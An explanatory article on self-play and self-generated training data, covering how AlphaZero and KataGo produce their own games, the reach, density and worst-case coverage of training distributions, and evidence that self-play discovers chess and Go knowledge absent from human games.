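# Self-play and self-generated training data: can they cover situations beyond human experience?

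## Self-play, training distributions and what it means to cover a situation

Self-play trains an AI system by having it play all sides of a game and learn from those games. It is one way of making self-generated data, which are training examples produced by the system being trained rather than by people. Self-play has produced programs that play Go, chess and several other games better than any human. Researchers now apply the same idea to language models, which can generate tasks and practise on them.

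Self-play is interesting because learning by imitation has a limit. Training shapes a system's behaviour only through the situations that the training contains. A program that learns Go from records of human games is trained on the positions that human players reached and the moves they chose there. Once it plays better than people do, it will choose moves that people would not have chosen, and its games will reach positions that the records rarely or never contain. The same problem arises outside games. A system that runs a laboratory better than any scientist will create circumstances that no human has recorded, which raises the question of what it should have learned from.

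One answer is for the system to produce the data itself. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that existing human data cannot contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs, and that any fixed procedure for making synthetic data soon falls behind the system it trains, so the data has to improve as the system does. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through learning by trial and error, as Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (2026).

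In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Levine (2026) trains models without any human data. One model writes small computer programs and a second learns to predict their output. The first earns a reward for output at the edge of what the second can predict. The second model's predictions on natural data, which neither model had trained on, improved predictably as computation increased. Levine describes such a source of data as limited by compute rather than human knowledge. However, a limitless supply of data does not necessarily contain the right situations.

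### How self-play produces its data

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. It assigns a probability to each available action, given what the system observes. A *reward* is a number the system receives for what it does, such as 1 for winning a game and −1 for losing one, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. Most of the famous self-play results concern *two-player zero-sum games*, such as Go, chess and backgammon, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The rules of these three games are enough to determine who has won, so nobody has to judge the games.

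The *training distribution* is how often each kind of situation occurs in the training data. In a game, it depends on the starting position and on both players' policies. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses the formal version, the state visitation distribution, which is how often each state comes up when two policies play from the start of the game.

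The choice of opponent therefore determines what a system learns from. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, agents that trained against their own current policy did better than agents that trained only against one fixed strategy. The researchers hypothesize that a fixed opponent keeps leading to the same lines of play, while self-play provides weak opponents early and stronger ones as the agent improves.

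Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned by playing against itself in the 1950s. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by choosing the moves for both sides, starting from random weights. With no built-in knowledge of good play, it reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. A later version with added hand-designed features lost a 40-game session against former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. The training distribution changed greatly as the network learned. Its initial random play produced games of several hundred or even several thousand moves, while human games usually take 50 to 60.

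### Reach, density and worst-case coverage

*Coverage* is how well the training distribution prepares a system for the situations it meets in use. The word can refer to three things, and a system may have one without the others.

*Reach* is whether a kind of situation occurs in training at all. Backgammon players may offer to double the stakes during a game, and Tesauro left these decisions out of TD-Gammon's training. More games of the same sort would never have taught the network when to double. Tesauro instead made doubling decisions by putting the network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s, and Robertie still found minor errors in them.

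*Density* is whether the situation occurs often enough for the system to learn it. A backgammon player can win triple stakes, but this happens so rarely that Tesauro gave the network no output for it. Suppose an event comes up once in 100,000 games. Self-play reaches it, but a network that trains on 200,000 games will encounter it only about twice among some ten million ordinary positions, which gives it hardly anything to learn from.

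*Worst-case coverage* is whether the system still performs well when an opponent chooses the situation. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a simple example. An agent trained against a single baseline opponent beat that opponent by an average score of 14.5 to 0.1 over 20 matches, but lost 0.7 to 14.3 against an agent with self-play training. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the random variation in its training had not prepared it for unfamiliar opponents.

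That second air-hockey agent had not trained to exploit any particular opponent, and one that does can be far more damaging. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) starts from the premise that policies that do very well against regular opponents can fail catastrophically against one trained explicitly to beat them. The usual measure of this weakness is *exploitability*, which is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against a fixed strategy than against perfect play. In a two-player zero-sum game, exploitability is zero for a strategy that belongs to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

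### How far a good training result carries over

A short piece of algebra connects the three parts of coverage. Let p(s) be the share of training situations that are of kind s, let q(s) be the share in use, and let loss(s) be the system's average error on that kind, on any scale that never goes below zero. Then the average loss in use is

E_q[loss] = Σ q(s) · loss(s) = Σ (q(s)/p(s)) · p(s) · loss(s) ≤ max_s (q(s)/p(s)) · E_p[loss]

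The last step replaces every ratio q(s)/p(s) with the largest one, which cannot make the sum smaller because no term is negative. The average error in use is therefore at most the average error in training multiplied by the largest factor by which any kind of situation is more common in use than in training.

If a kind of situation occurs in use but never in training, p(s) is zero and there is no bound, which is a failure of reach. If it occurs in training but much more rarely than in use, the bound exists but is weak, which is the problem of density. Worst-case coverage concerns q, the distribution of situations in use. Ordinary opponents may produce a q much like p, but an adversary chooses q and will put as much weight as possible on situations where the loss is high.

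An example with invented numbers shows how easily the guarantee becomes useless. Suppose a program's loss is 1 when it misjudges who is winning and 0 when it is right, and the loss averages 0.001 over the training positions. Suppose also that one kind of position makes up one in a million training positions, but half of the positions to which an opponent steers the game. The ratio is 0.5 / 0.000001 = 500,000, so the bound is 500,000 × 0.001 = 500. The loss can never exceed 1, so a bound of 500 guarantees nothing.

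The program could misjudge every position of that kind and add only 0.000001 to its average training loss, a thousandth of the total and too little for anyone watching the average to notice. Against the steering opponent, however, it would be wrong at least half of the time, so this problem is not a result of crude algebra.

Lowering the average loss is a poor remedy, because the training loss would have to fall 5,000-fold to bring the ceiling down to 0.1. Changing the training distribution works much better. If the neglected kind made up 1 percent of the training positions and the average loss stayed at 0.001, the ratio would drop to 50 and the ceiling to 0.05. But somebody has to know which kind of position to add.

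A program may still succeed when the bound is useless, because neural networks often cope with new situations that resemble familiar ones. Go programs depend on this. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, put the number of possible states in Go at roughly 10¹⁷², whereas KataGo, the self-play program they studied, had trained on about 57 million games. Beyond the opening, almost every position in a new game is one KataGo has never seen. Its strength depends on how well it generalises from one position to others of the same kind, which cannot be worked out from the algebra.

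### The rules of Go

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from Go, and following it requires only a few of the game's rules. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing *stones* on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and the stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that connect along the grid lines form a *group*, and the empty points directly next to a group are its *liberties*. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of an empty board and two in the corner. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy group, the whole group is *captured* and removed from the board. Even a group of forty stones can be captured in one move if it has only one liberty left.

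A group becomes safe by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called *eyes*. In the simplest case, each eye is a single point. The opponent would have to fill both points to capture the group, but a stone played in either one has no liberties and captures nothing, because the group still has the other. A surrounded group without two eyes usually has to break out or capture some of the stones around it before it runs out of liberties. The outcome of such a race depends on the exact number of liberties, and a player who miscounts can lose a large part of the board in one move.

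Some captures could repeat forever. Black captures a single white stone, White captures the stone that took it, and the board is back where it was. The *ko* rule forbids the immediate recapture, so White has to play elsewhere first. The broader *superko* rule forbids any play that recreates an earlier position in the game.

A player may also *pass*, and two passes in a row end the game. Under *area scoring*, each player counts the points their stones occupy plus the empty points that their stones alone surround, and the higher total wins. Human players normally stop early, agree on which stones are certain to be captured, and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, common in computer Go, skip this step. Such a stone still counts unless it has been captured, and the opponent can't count the empty points around it. Wang and colleagues used a slightly modified version, which automatically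 removes enemy stones only from areas whose surrounding groups would survive even if their owner passed on every turn. A program that passes too soon under these rules can lose a game that human players would have scored as a win.

*Handicap stones* offset a difference in strength by letting the weaker player, who takes Black, begin with several stones already on the board. Wang and colleagues estimate that a professional given nine handicap stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

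### What "superhuman" has meant

In practice, a game program counts as superhuman when it usually beats strong humans, or beats other programs that do. The best-known case is AlphaGo, which won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the match. Many later programs have played no such match, and their strength is estimated by comparing them, directly or through other programs, with programs that have played strong humans.

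Wang and colleagues set out one such chain for KataGo. They started from ELF OpenGo, another program, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Even a perfect score over 20 games is compatible with a true win rate of about 83 percent, so they had to assume that ELF OpenGo would beat the best human at least 90 percent of the time. From that assumption and the results of games between programs, they estimated that KataGo, examining 512 positions per move, would rate about 4500 on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. The top human was rated 3845, and a gap of that size corresponds to about 98 wins in 100 for KataGo. With no look-ahead, the same network was rated around 2738, the level of a weak professional.

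The calculation assumes that strength is transitive, so that a program that beats ELF OpenGo will also beat the people ELF OpenGo beats. It also averages over opponents who play their normal game. Wang and colleagues advise caution about rankings from public Go servers, partly because people there can play the same bot repeatedly and adjust to it while the bot stays the same. A program can do well on such an average and still lose almost every game to one particular opponent. Wang and colleagues trained such an opponent for KataGo, although that opponent loses to human amateurs.

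## How AlphaZero generates its own training data

AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) entirely by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game but no human games or advice about good play. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which estimates who is winning and which moves are promising, with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations. The network starts with random weights, so the first games are nearly random. Each batch of games is then used to train the network that plays the next batch.

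### One pass through the loop

The network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The first, p, assigns a probability to each legal move. The second, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the game's outcome for the player about to move. Some earlier programs used separate policy and value networks for these two jobs.

The search then examines the position 800 times. Each time, it follows a path of moves from the current position until it arrives at a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that new position, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move along the path. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, write the rule for choosing the path as follows. At each step, the search takes the move a with the highest value of

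Q(s,a) + c_puct · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average value found after playing move a in position s, P(s,a) is the network's probability for that move, N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and c_puct is a constant. The rule favours moves that have worked well so far. It also gives moves that the network rates highly a bonus, which shrinks as the search visits them more.

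After 800 visits, the shares of visits that went to each available move form a new set of move probabilities, π, which the program uses to choose its move. It then chooses the other side's reply with the same network and search. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position in the game becomes a training example, with π as the target for p and z as the target for v.

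Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. The cross-entropy term, −πᵀ log p, sums −π log p over all the moves and is smallest when p equals π. The last term penalises large weights, which keeps the network from fitting its examples too closely. AlphaZero uses the updated network in its next games, and the loop starts again.

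### A worked position

Suppose Black is to move and has four reasonable choices. All the numbers are invented, and c_puct is 1.

| Move | Network's probability p | Average value found by search | Visits | Training target π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.11 | 120 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.06 | 36 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 640 | 0.800 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.03 | 4 | 0.005 |

The network gives A a much higher probability than the other moves, so A has the largest bonus and gets most of the early visits. But the positions that follow A are only slightly good for Black, and those that follow C are clearly better, so the visits shift to C. The square root of 800 is about 28.3, so by the end A's bonus is 0.60 × 28.3 / 121 = 0.14 and C's is 0.10 × 28.3 / 641 = 0.004. Adding the average values gives both moves a score of about 0.25. B and D also score about 0.25, because the rule sends each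 visit to the move with the highest current score.

The cross-entropy for this position is 2.00, and it would fall to 0.63 if p matched π exactly. Training therefore moves probability from A to C. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts with a network that already favours C, so it can use more of its 800 visits to explore the moves that follow C.

Suppose v was 0.10 and Black went on to win. The squared error is (1 − 0.10)² = 0.81. If Black had lost, it would have been (−1 − 0.10)² = 1.21. A single result is weak evidence about the position, since either side may have blundered fifty moves later. Over many games, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average result. If Black wins 60 out of 100 games from positions like this one and loses 40, the best value for v is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

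### Why the data are better than the network that produced them

In the example, the network alone would have played A, but its training data has C as the move to learn. The network is learning from a stronger player, the same network plus the search.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports how much search strengthens AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero developed. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. A gap of 200 points corresponds to winning 75 percent of games. At a gap of 2,130 points, the Elo formula predicts that the network alone would win fewer than one game in 200,000.

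The search has two advantages over the network. First, it applies the rules, so it examines positions that would actually follow from each move, and if a line reaches the end of the game, it uses the true result instead of an estimate. Second, it averages many evaluations. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel out in such an average. This works when some estimates are too high and others too low, but if the network misjudges every position in a line of play in the same way, the average will be wrong too. More generally, Trudeau and Bowling state that search improves the policy as long as the value estimates it uses are accurate enough.

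David Wu, who created KataGo, describes the process in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo* as a feedback loop. The search builds on the network to produce a stronger player, and the network improves by learning to predict what that player does.

The games become harder as the network improves, because both sides use it. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 19 hours its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive and surrounding territory, and after 70 hours they were balanced, with several battles at once. It learned some things in a different order from humans. Human beginners learn early about the *ladder*, a chain of forced captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned it much later.

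Minimizing the loss does not guarantee that a new network will be stronger than the old one. AlphaGo Zero therefore required a new network to win more than 55 percent of 400 test games before it could generate training data. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating rose smoothly, without the oscillation and forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect.

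### What widens the range of positions

If both sides always played the most visited move, the same network would produce nearly the same game every time, so AlphaGo Zero introduces randomness in two places.

AlphaZero adds noise to the network's move probabilities at the root of the search, which is the current position on the board. The search replaces each move's probability p with 0.75p + 0.25η, where the η values are random and add up to 1 across all the moves. In Go, a few moves receive most of the noise. If a move with a probability of 0.001 receives 0.40 of the noise, its probability rises to about 0.10. The search will then explore the move properly, but can still reject it.

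AlphaGo Zero also chooses each of the first 30 moves of a training game at random, in proportion to π. In the worked position, it would play A 15% of the time and D 0.5% of the time. After move 30, it always plays the move its search visited most.

This randomness mostly produces variations on the way the program already plays. Suppose a kind of position arises only after three particular moves, each of which the program plays 1 percent of the time. It will come up in one game in a million, or only about 21 times in the 21 million Go games reported in the AlphaZero preprint. If the position requires five such moves, the expected number of appearances is 0.002, so the training data will almost certainly contain no examples of it.

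AlphaGo Zero also resigned games it had clearly lost, which saved computation but removed the rest of those games from the data. It played 10 percent of its games to the end to check that it was not resigning too soon.

KataGo's training games are much more varied. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) trained it on boards from 9×9 to 19×19 and under several versions of the superko rule. He also varied the *komi*, the points White receives for moving second. Komi is normally about 7, but in 5 percent of games Wu drew it from a far wider range. Another 5 percent were handicap games, in which Black received up to three extra moves.

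KataGo also varied its starting positions. It opened each game with a random number of moves, about 14 on average on the full board, sampled directly from the network's probabilities without search. In 5 percent of games it branched off early by picking three to ten legal moves at random and playing the best of them, which produced very unusual openings. In 2.5 percent of positions it tried an alternative move and searched for the best reply, to teach the network how to answer moves a strong player would not make. KataGo never resigned, but it recorded fewer training examples from positions where one side was almost certain to lose.

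Wu also added forced exploration, because a good move can look bad at its first evaluation and the ordinary search may then never return to it. Once a move at the root has received a visit, KataGo gives it at least √(2 · P · N) visits, where P is its probability after noise and N is the total number of visits so far. For P = 0.10 and N = 600, that is about 11 visits. KataGo then removes these extra visits from π, unless the search found that the move was good, so that the network doesn't learn to imitate the exploration.

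Two further changes made KataGo learn faster. A game provides a target π for every searched move but only one result, so the value estimate improves slowly. Wu therefore had KataGo search thoroughly on a random quarter of the turns and quickly on the rest, and trained it only on the thorough searches. This let KataGo finish more games with the same computation. Wu also trained the network to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board at the end. Ownership indicates where a game was lost. In shorter test runs, KataGo took about 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength without the mixed searches, and 1.65 times as long without the ownership and score predictions.

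Wu varied the rules and openings for a different reason, to help amateurs analyse their games, which contain mistakes that strong self-play would never produce. He thought these settings probably had little effect on KataGo's strength, which is plausible because rating games between strong programs rarely contain such positions. Ratings therefore give developers little reason to train on a wider range of positions. Wu had to choose each kind of variety in advance, and KataGo's developers added positions with looping groups of stones only after other researchers had exposed a weakness there.

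### Experiments that change the distribution

Trudeau and Bowling pointed out that AlphaZero explores late positions much less than early ones, because it starts every game from the opening position and stops sampling moves early in the game. Their alternative, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions from earlier games or searches and starts many of its training games from them. It therefore samples moves throughout the game, not only near the beginning. These training games are also shorter, so the same amount of computation yields more independent results. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit learned more than AlphaZero from the same number of training steps and beat it in direct matches.

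*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a more selective way to choose starting positions. Half of the games begin after zero to eight random moves. The other half normally begin from archived positions where the search had found a few plausible moves, and the program plays one that was not played in the earlier game.

Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020) tested three changes to Expert Iteration in fourteen board games in *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*. Expert Iteration is the general form of AlphaZero's training loop, in which a policy guides a search and learns to imitate it. The first change gave long and short games equal weight in training, since long games otherwise contribute more positions. The second trained more often on positions where the policy and the search disagreed. The third added an exploratory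 policy, with a weight of one tenth in choosing each move, to steer games towards such disagreements.

The simplest change, equal weighting, did best. Its players took nine of the 28 top places (two per game) in a ranking of all the trained players, against three for ordinary Expert Iteration. The exploratory policy reduced the average win rate when used alone. All three changes together produced win rates of 60 to 85 percent against the ordinary method in five of the 14 games after 51 training games. By 200 training games, the average advantage was small, and the ordinary method was well ahead in two of the 14.

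These experiments were small, with 200 training games per run and simple linear models instead of deep networks, but they show that the same change can help in one game and hurt in another. The exploratory policy's poor result also fits a trade-off that Trudeau and Bowling describe. Exploratory moves produce more varied positions, but they are weaker, so the game results reflect weaker play.

### The scale of the data

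AlphaZero trained separately on chess, shogi and Go, each for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion samples. The 2017 preprint reports 44 million training games for chess, 24 million for shogi and 21 million for Go, which is roughly 65, 119 and 137 samples per game played. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks.

The usual figure of 10¹⁷² for the number of Go positions comes from allowing each of the 361 points to be empty, black or white. MathWorld gives this number as an upper bound of 3³⁶¹, or about 1.74 × 10¹⁷². Only about 1 percent of these arrangements are legal, which leaves around 2 × 10¹⁷⁰. Even if all of AlphaZero's 2.9 billion samples were different, they would cover about one legal position in 10¹⁶¹, and the share would remain negligible with any realistic increase in computation.

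The samples are also unevenly spread. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) counted how often each position occurred when AlphaZero programs played Connect Four and Pentago, another board game. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, meaning that a few positions were very common and many were rare. Random play gave a similar pattern. Some of this unevenness comes from the structure of the game, because every game passes through the starting position and then branches at each move. A kind of position that makes up one in a million samples would still appear about 2,900 times in AlphaZero's training.

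### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The original AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play, while its value network learned to predict the winners of self-play games. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later one beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. A third version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games in a row against top professionals in January 2017. It used almost the same methods as AlphaGo Zero but, like the earlier versions, started from human games.

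AlphaGo Zero used no human games. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11.

AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 partly because it had a better network design, not only because it trained without human data. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the design were worth about 600 Elo points each. For a fairer comparison, they trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train from scratch.

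AlphaZero applied the method to three games with almost no adjustments. The 2017 preprint reported a 100-game match in each. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), the version published in *Science* in December 2018, reported new matches.

| Game | Opponent | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
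| Shogi | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2 percent wins |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61 percent wins |

The preprint's matches allowed one minute per move. Later matches allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so each program could spend more time on difficult positions. In chess, AlphaZero's share of the points fell from 64 to 57 percent, counting a draw as half a point. The reported training time for Go rose from 34 hours to 13 days. AlphaZero still won, and it also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings.

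AlphaZero also beat Stockfish in chess matches that started from each of the most common human openings. Silver and colleagues took this as a sign that it had mastered a wide range of chess. However, AlphaZero had often played these openings in training, so the matches tested positions that self-play had already reached.

### What the rules supply

The loop depends on an exact simulator. The rules determine the position that follows any legal move, and AlphaZero uses them at every step of its search. An approximate simulator would be much less useful for looking far ahead. If it got 1 percent of moves wrong, about 40 percent of its fifty-move sequences would contain at least one error. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, plans with a learned model, but its training games still follow the real rules.

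The loop also depends on an exact *grader*, the method used to judge whether an outcome is good. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero under Tromp-Taylor scoring because human scoring is not well defined if a Go game stops before the boundaries are settled. In chess and shogi, the researchers stopped very long games and counted them as draws.

A grader with a consistent error would affect the data as well as the scores. If it wrongly awarded wins to Black in one kind of position, the network would learn to give those positions a high value for Black, and the search would favour moves that lead to them when playing Black. The next round of games would then contain more of these positions, and the results would appear to confirm the mistake.

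## Evidence that self-play goes beyond human experience

A program could beat every human at chess or Go using only ideas that people already know, by calculating further ahead. Showing that self-play games contain knowledge that human games lack therefore requires evidence that separates knowledge from calculation.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Stockfish evaluated positions using features that people had chosen, such as piece values and king safety. AlphaZero did far more arithmetic for each position, but it could win with far fewer positions because it was better at selecting which ones to examine and at evaluating them.

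The comparison with humans is less clear, because people look at far fewer positions than either program. KataGo is superhuman only with search. Its network alone plays like a weak professional, which is still impressive because professionals look ahead.

DeepMind compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design that learned from human games. The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better but played worse, and because the designs were the same, only the training can explain the difference. A perfect predictor of human moves would also reproduce human mistakes, so at some point better prediction stops producing better play.

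### Human openings, found again and sometimes dropped

Silver and colleagues listed the 12 chess openings that each appear more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero found all 12 without seeing a human game. How often it played each opening in self-play rose and fell during training, so an opening common in the data at one stage could be scarce later.

AlphaZero also arrived at many human ideas about chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations, although the network started with none of these concepts. It learned chess in roughly the order a course would teach it. According to The Decoder's *alphazero learns human concepts*, the network first learned the values of the pieces, then quickly learned a great deal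 about openings, which it refined over hundreds of thousands of further training steps.

These results show that self-play can rediscover what humans already know. However, openings are an easy test of how far self-play can explore, because they are only a few moves from the starting position.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go through self-play. Over 40 days of training, it found the *joseki* that humans play, which are standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. It then dropped some of them in favour of sequences that humans did not know, and top professionals now study these. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes David Silver's description of this among 26 accounts, many of them first-hand, of AI systems that surprised their developers.

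Silver's account is a recollection rather than a count of games, but it suggests that self-play can lose human knowledge instead of building on it. When the program finds a sequence it rates more highly, it plays the older one less often, so later networks have fewer examples of it to learn from.

### Moves that experts did not expect

The most famous surprise was AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016. The move was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Go players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some players thought that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, though Marc Lanctot, who was watching with colleagues at DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that the group spent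 the hour or two after the move unsure how the game would go.

AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 probability that a human would play move 37, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. It could estimate this because it was first trained to predict human experts' moves. That training also makes move 37 weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero's joseki. The probability was also not zero, so AlphaGo may have found the value of a move that is too rare in human games to be learned from them. Self-play would then have covered human experience more densely rather than reached beyond it.

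Poker is a clearer case. Libratus, which developed its strategy through self-play, beat top professionals at no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017, even though they received a record of all its hands at the end of each day. Noam Brown, one of its creators, recalled that human players usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the full pot. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held $100 or $200. Strong players avoided such bets because weak players had always made them, so a program that imitated the experts would have learned to avoid them too.

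Dharna and colleagues also describe Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk to each other. Playing as Germany, it built a navy and left its border with France weakly defended. As England, it once abandoned its entire homeland and later recaptured it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, now gives up home territory more readily as a result. However, Diplodocus had learned partly from human play. Its German strategy also worked because most French players did not attack, and an opponent who expected it might have exploited the weak border.

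Rediscoveries can also be informative. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Agents called M-FOS played it repeatedly against opponents that were also learning, and arrived at a strategy for extorting cooperation that human theorists had identified only about a decade earlier. Dharna and colleagues point out that the strategy would have counted as a machine discovery if the agents had found it first.

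These cases were chosen for being surprising, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often self-play produces something new. It also relies heavily on experts' reactions, which can reflect human habits as much as the quality of a move.

### What AlphaZero's games contain that human games lack

A more systematic approach is to look for the knowledge inside the network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to find chess concepts in AlphaZero that are absent from human games, and taught some of them to grandmasters. Their final version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

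Schut and colleagues began by comparing positions from AlphaZero's games with those from grandmasters' games. The network receives each position as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one, called the layer's *activations*. For each set of games, they calculated the *rank* of these activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. They used 17,184 positions, more than the number of dimensions in any layer, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

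| Part of the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (the position itself) | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 (end of the network's main body) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 23 (choice of move) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

Human games span slightly more of the input space than AlphaZero's games, although Schut and colleagues warn that differences there may not be meaningful. Inside AlphaZero's network, its own games span about 5 percent more of layer 19 and 3 percent more of layer 23 than human games do. AlphaZero's positions are therefore no more varied as arrangements of pieces, but the network's representations of them are more varied.

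A space cannot fit inside one with fewer dimensions, so AlphaZero's games must span at least 412 directions in layer 19 that the human games do not. By the same reasoning, the human games span at least two input directions that AlphaZero's games lack, so the self-play data do not simply contain the human data.

The comparison favours AlphaZero in one respect, because its network learned from its own games and its layers may draw finer distinctions among the positions that arise in them. A network trained on human games might produce a different result.

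### How the concepts were found

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector, v, in the space of a layer's activations. To find one, they take a position and use AlphaZero's search to identify the line of play that it prefers and a clearly worse alternative. They then look for the vector that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that vᵀz⁺ₜ ≥ vᵀz⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

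z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better line and the worse one, and T is the length of the line. The product vᵀz measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the better line as in the worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it produces a vector with few non-zero entries, which keeps out irrelevant information. A vector of zeros would meet the condition as written but carry no information.

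For example, the preferred line might make White's pieces more active at every step. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. Schut and colleagues also compare the preferred line with worse lines that branch off after one or more moves, so a vector is less likely to satisfy all the conditions by accident. They ignore pairs of lines that the search rates about equally.

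Most vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or apply only to a single position, so the researchers filter them out. To find complex ideas, they start from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves.

They then test whether another network can learn the concept. This student network is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of positions that exemplify the concept. They train it on some of these positions and test it on others. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

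The final filter measures novelty. It tries to reconstruct v twice, first by combining directions from human games and then by combining directions from AlphaZero's games. A concept passes if the reconstruction from AlphaZero's games has the smaller error no matter how many directions are used. The filter removed another 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

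The teaching test also shows how much the choice of examples matters. After 50 passes through a small set of selected examples, the student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary self-play. Students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The student chose its moves without search, so its improvement did not come from deeper calculation.

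### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first attempted a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

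| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

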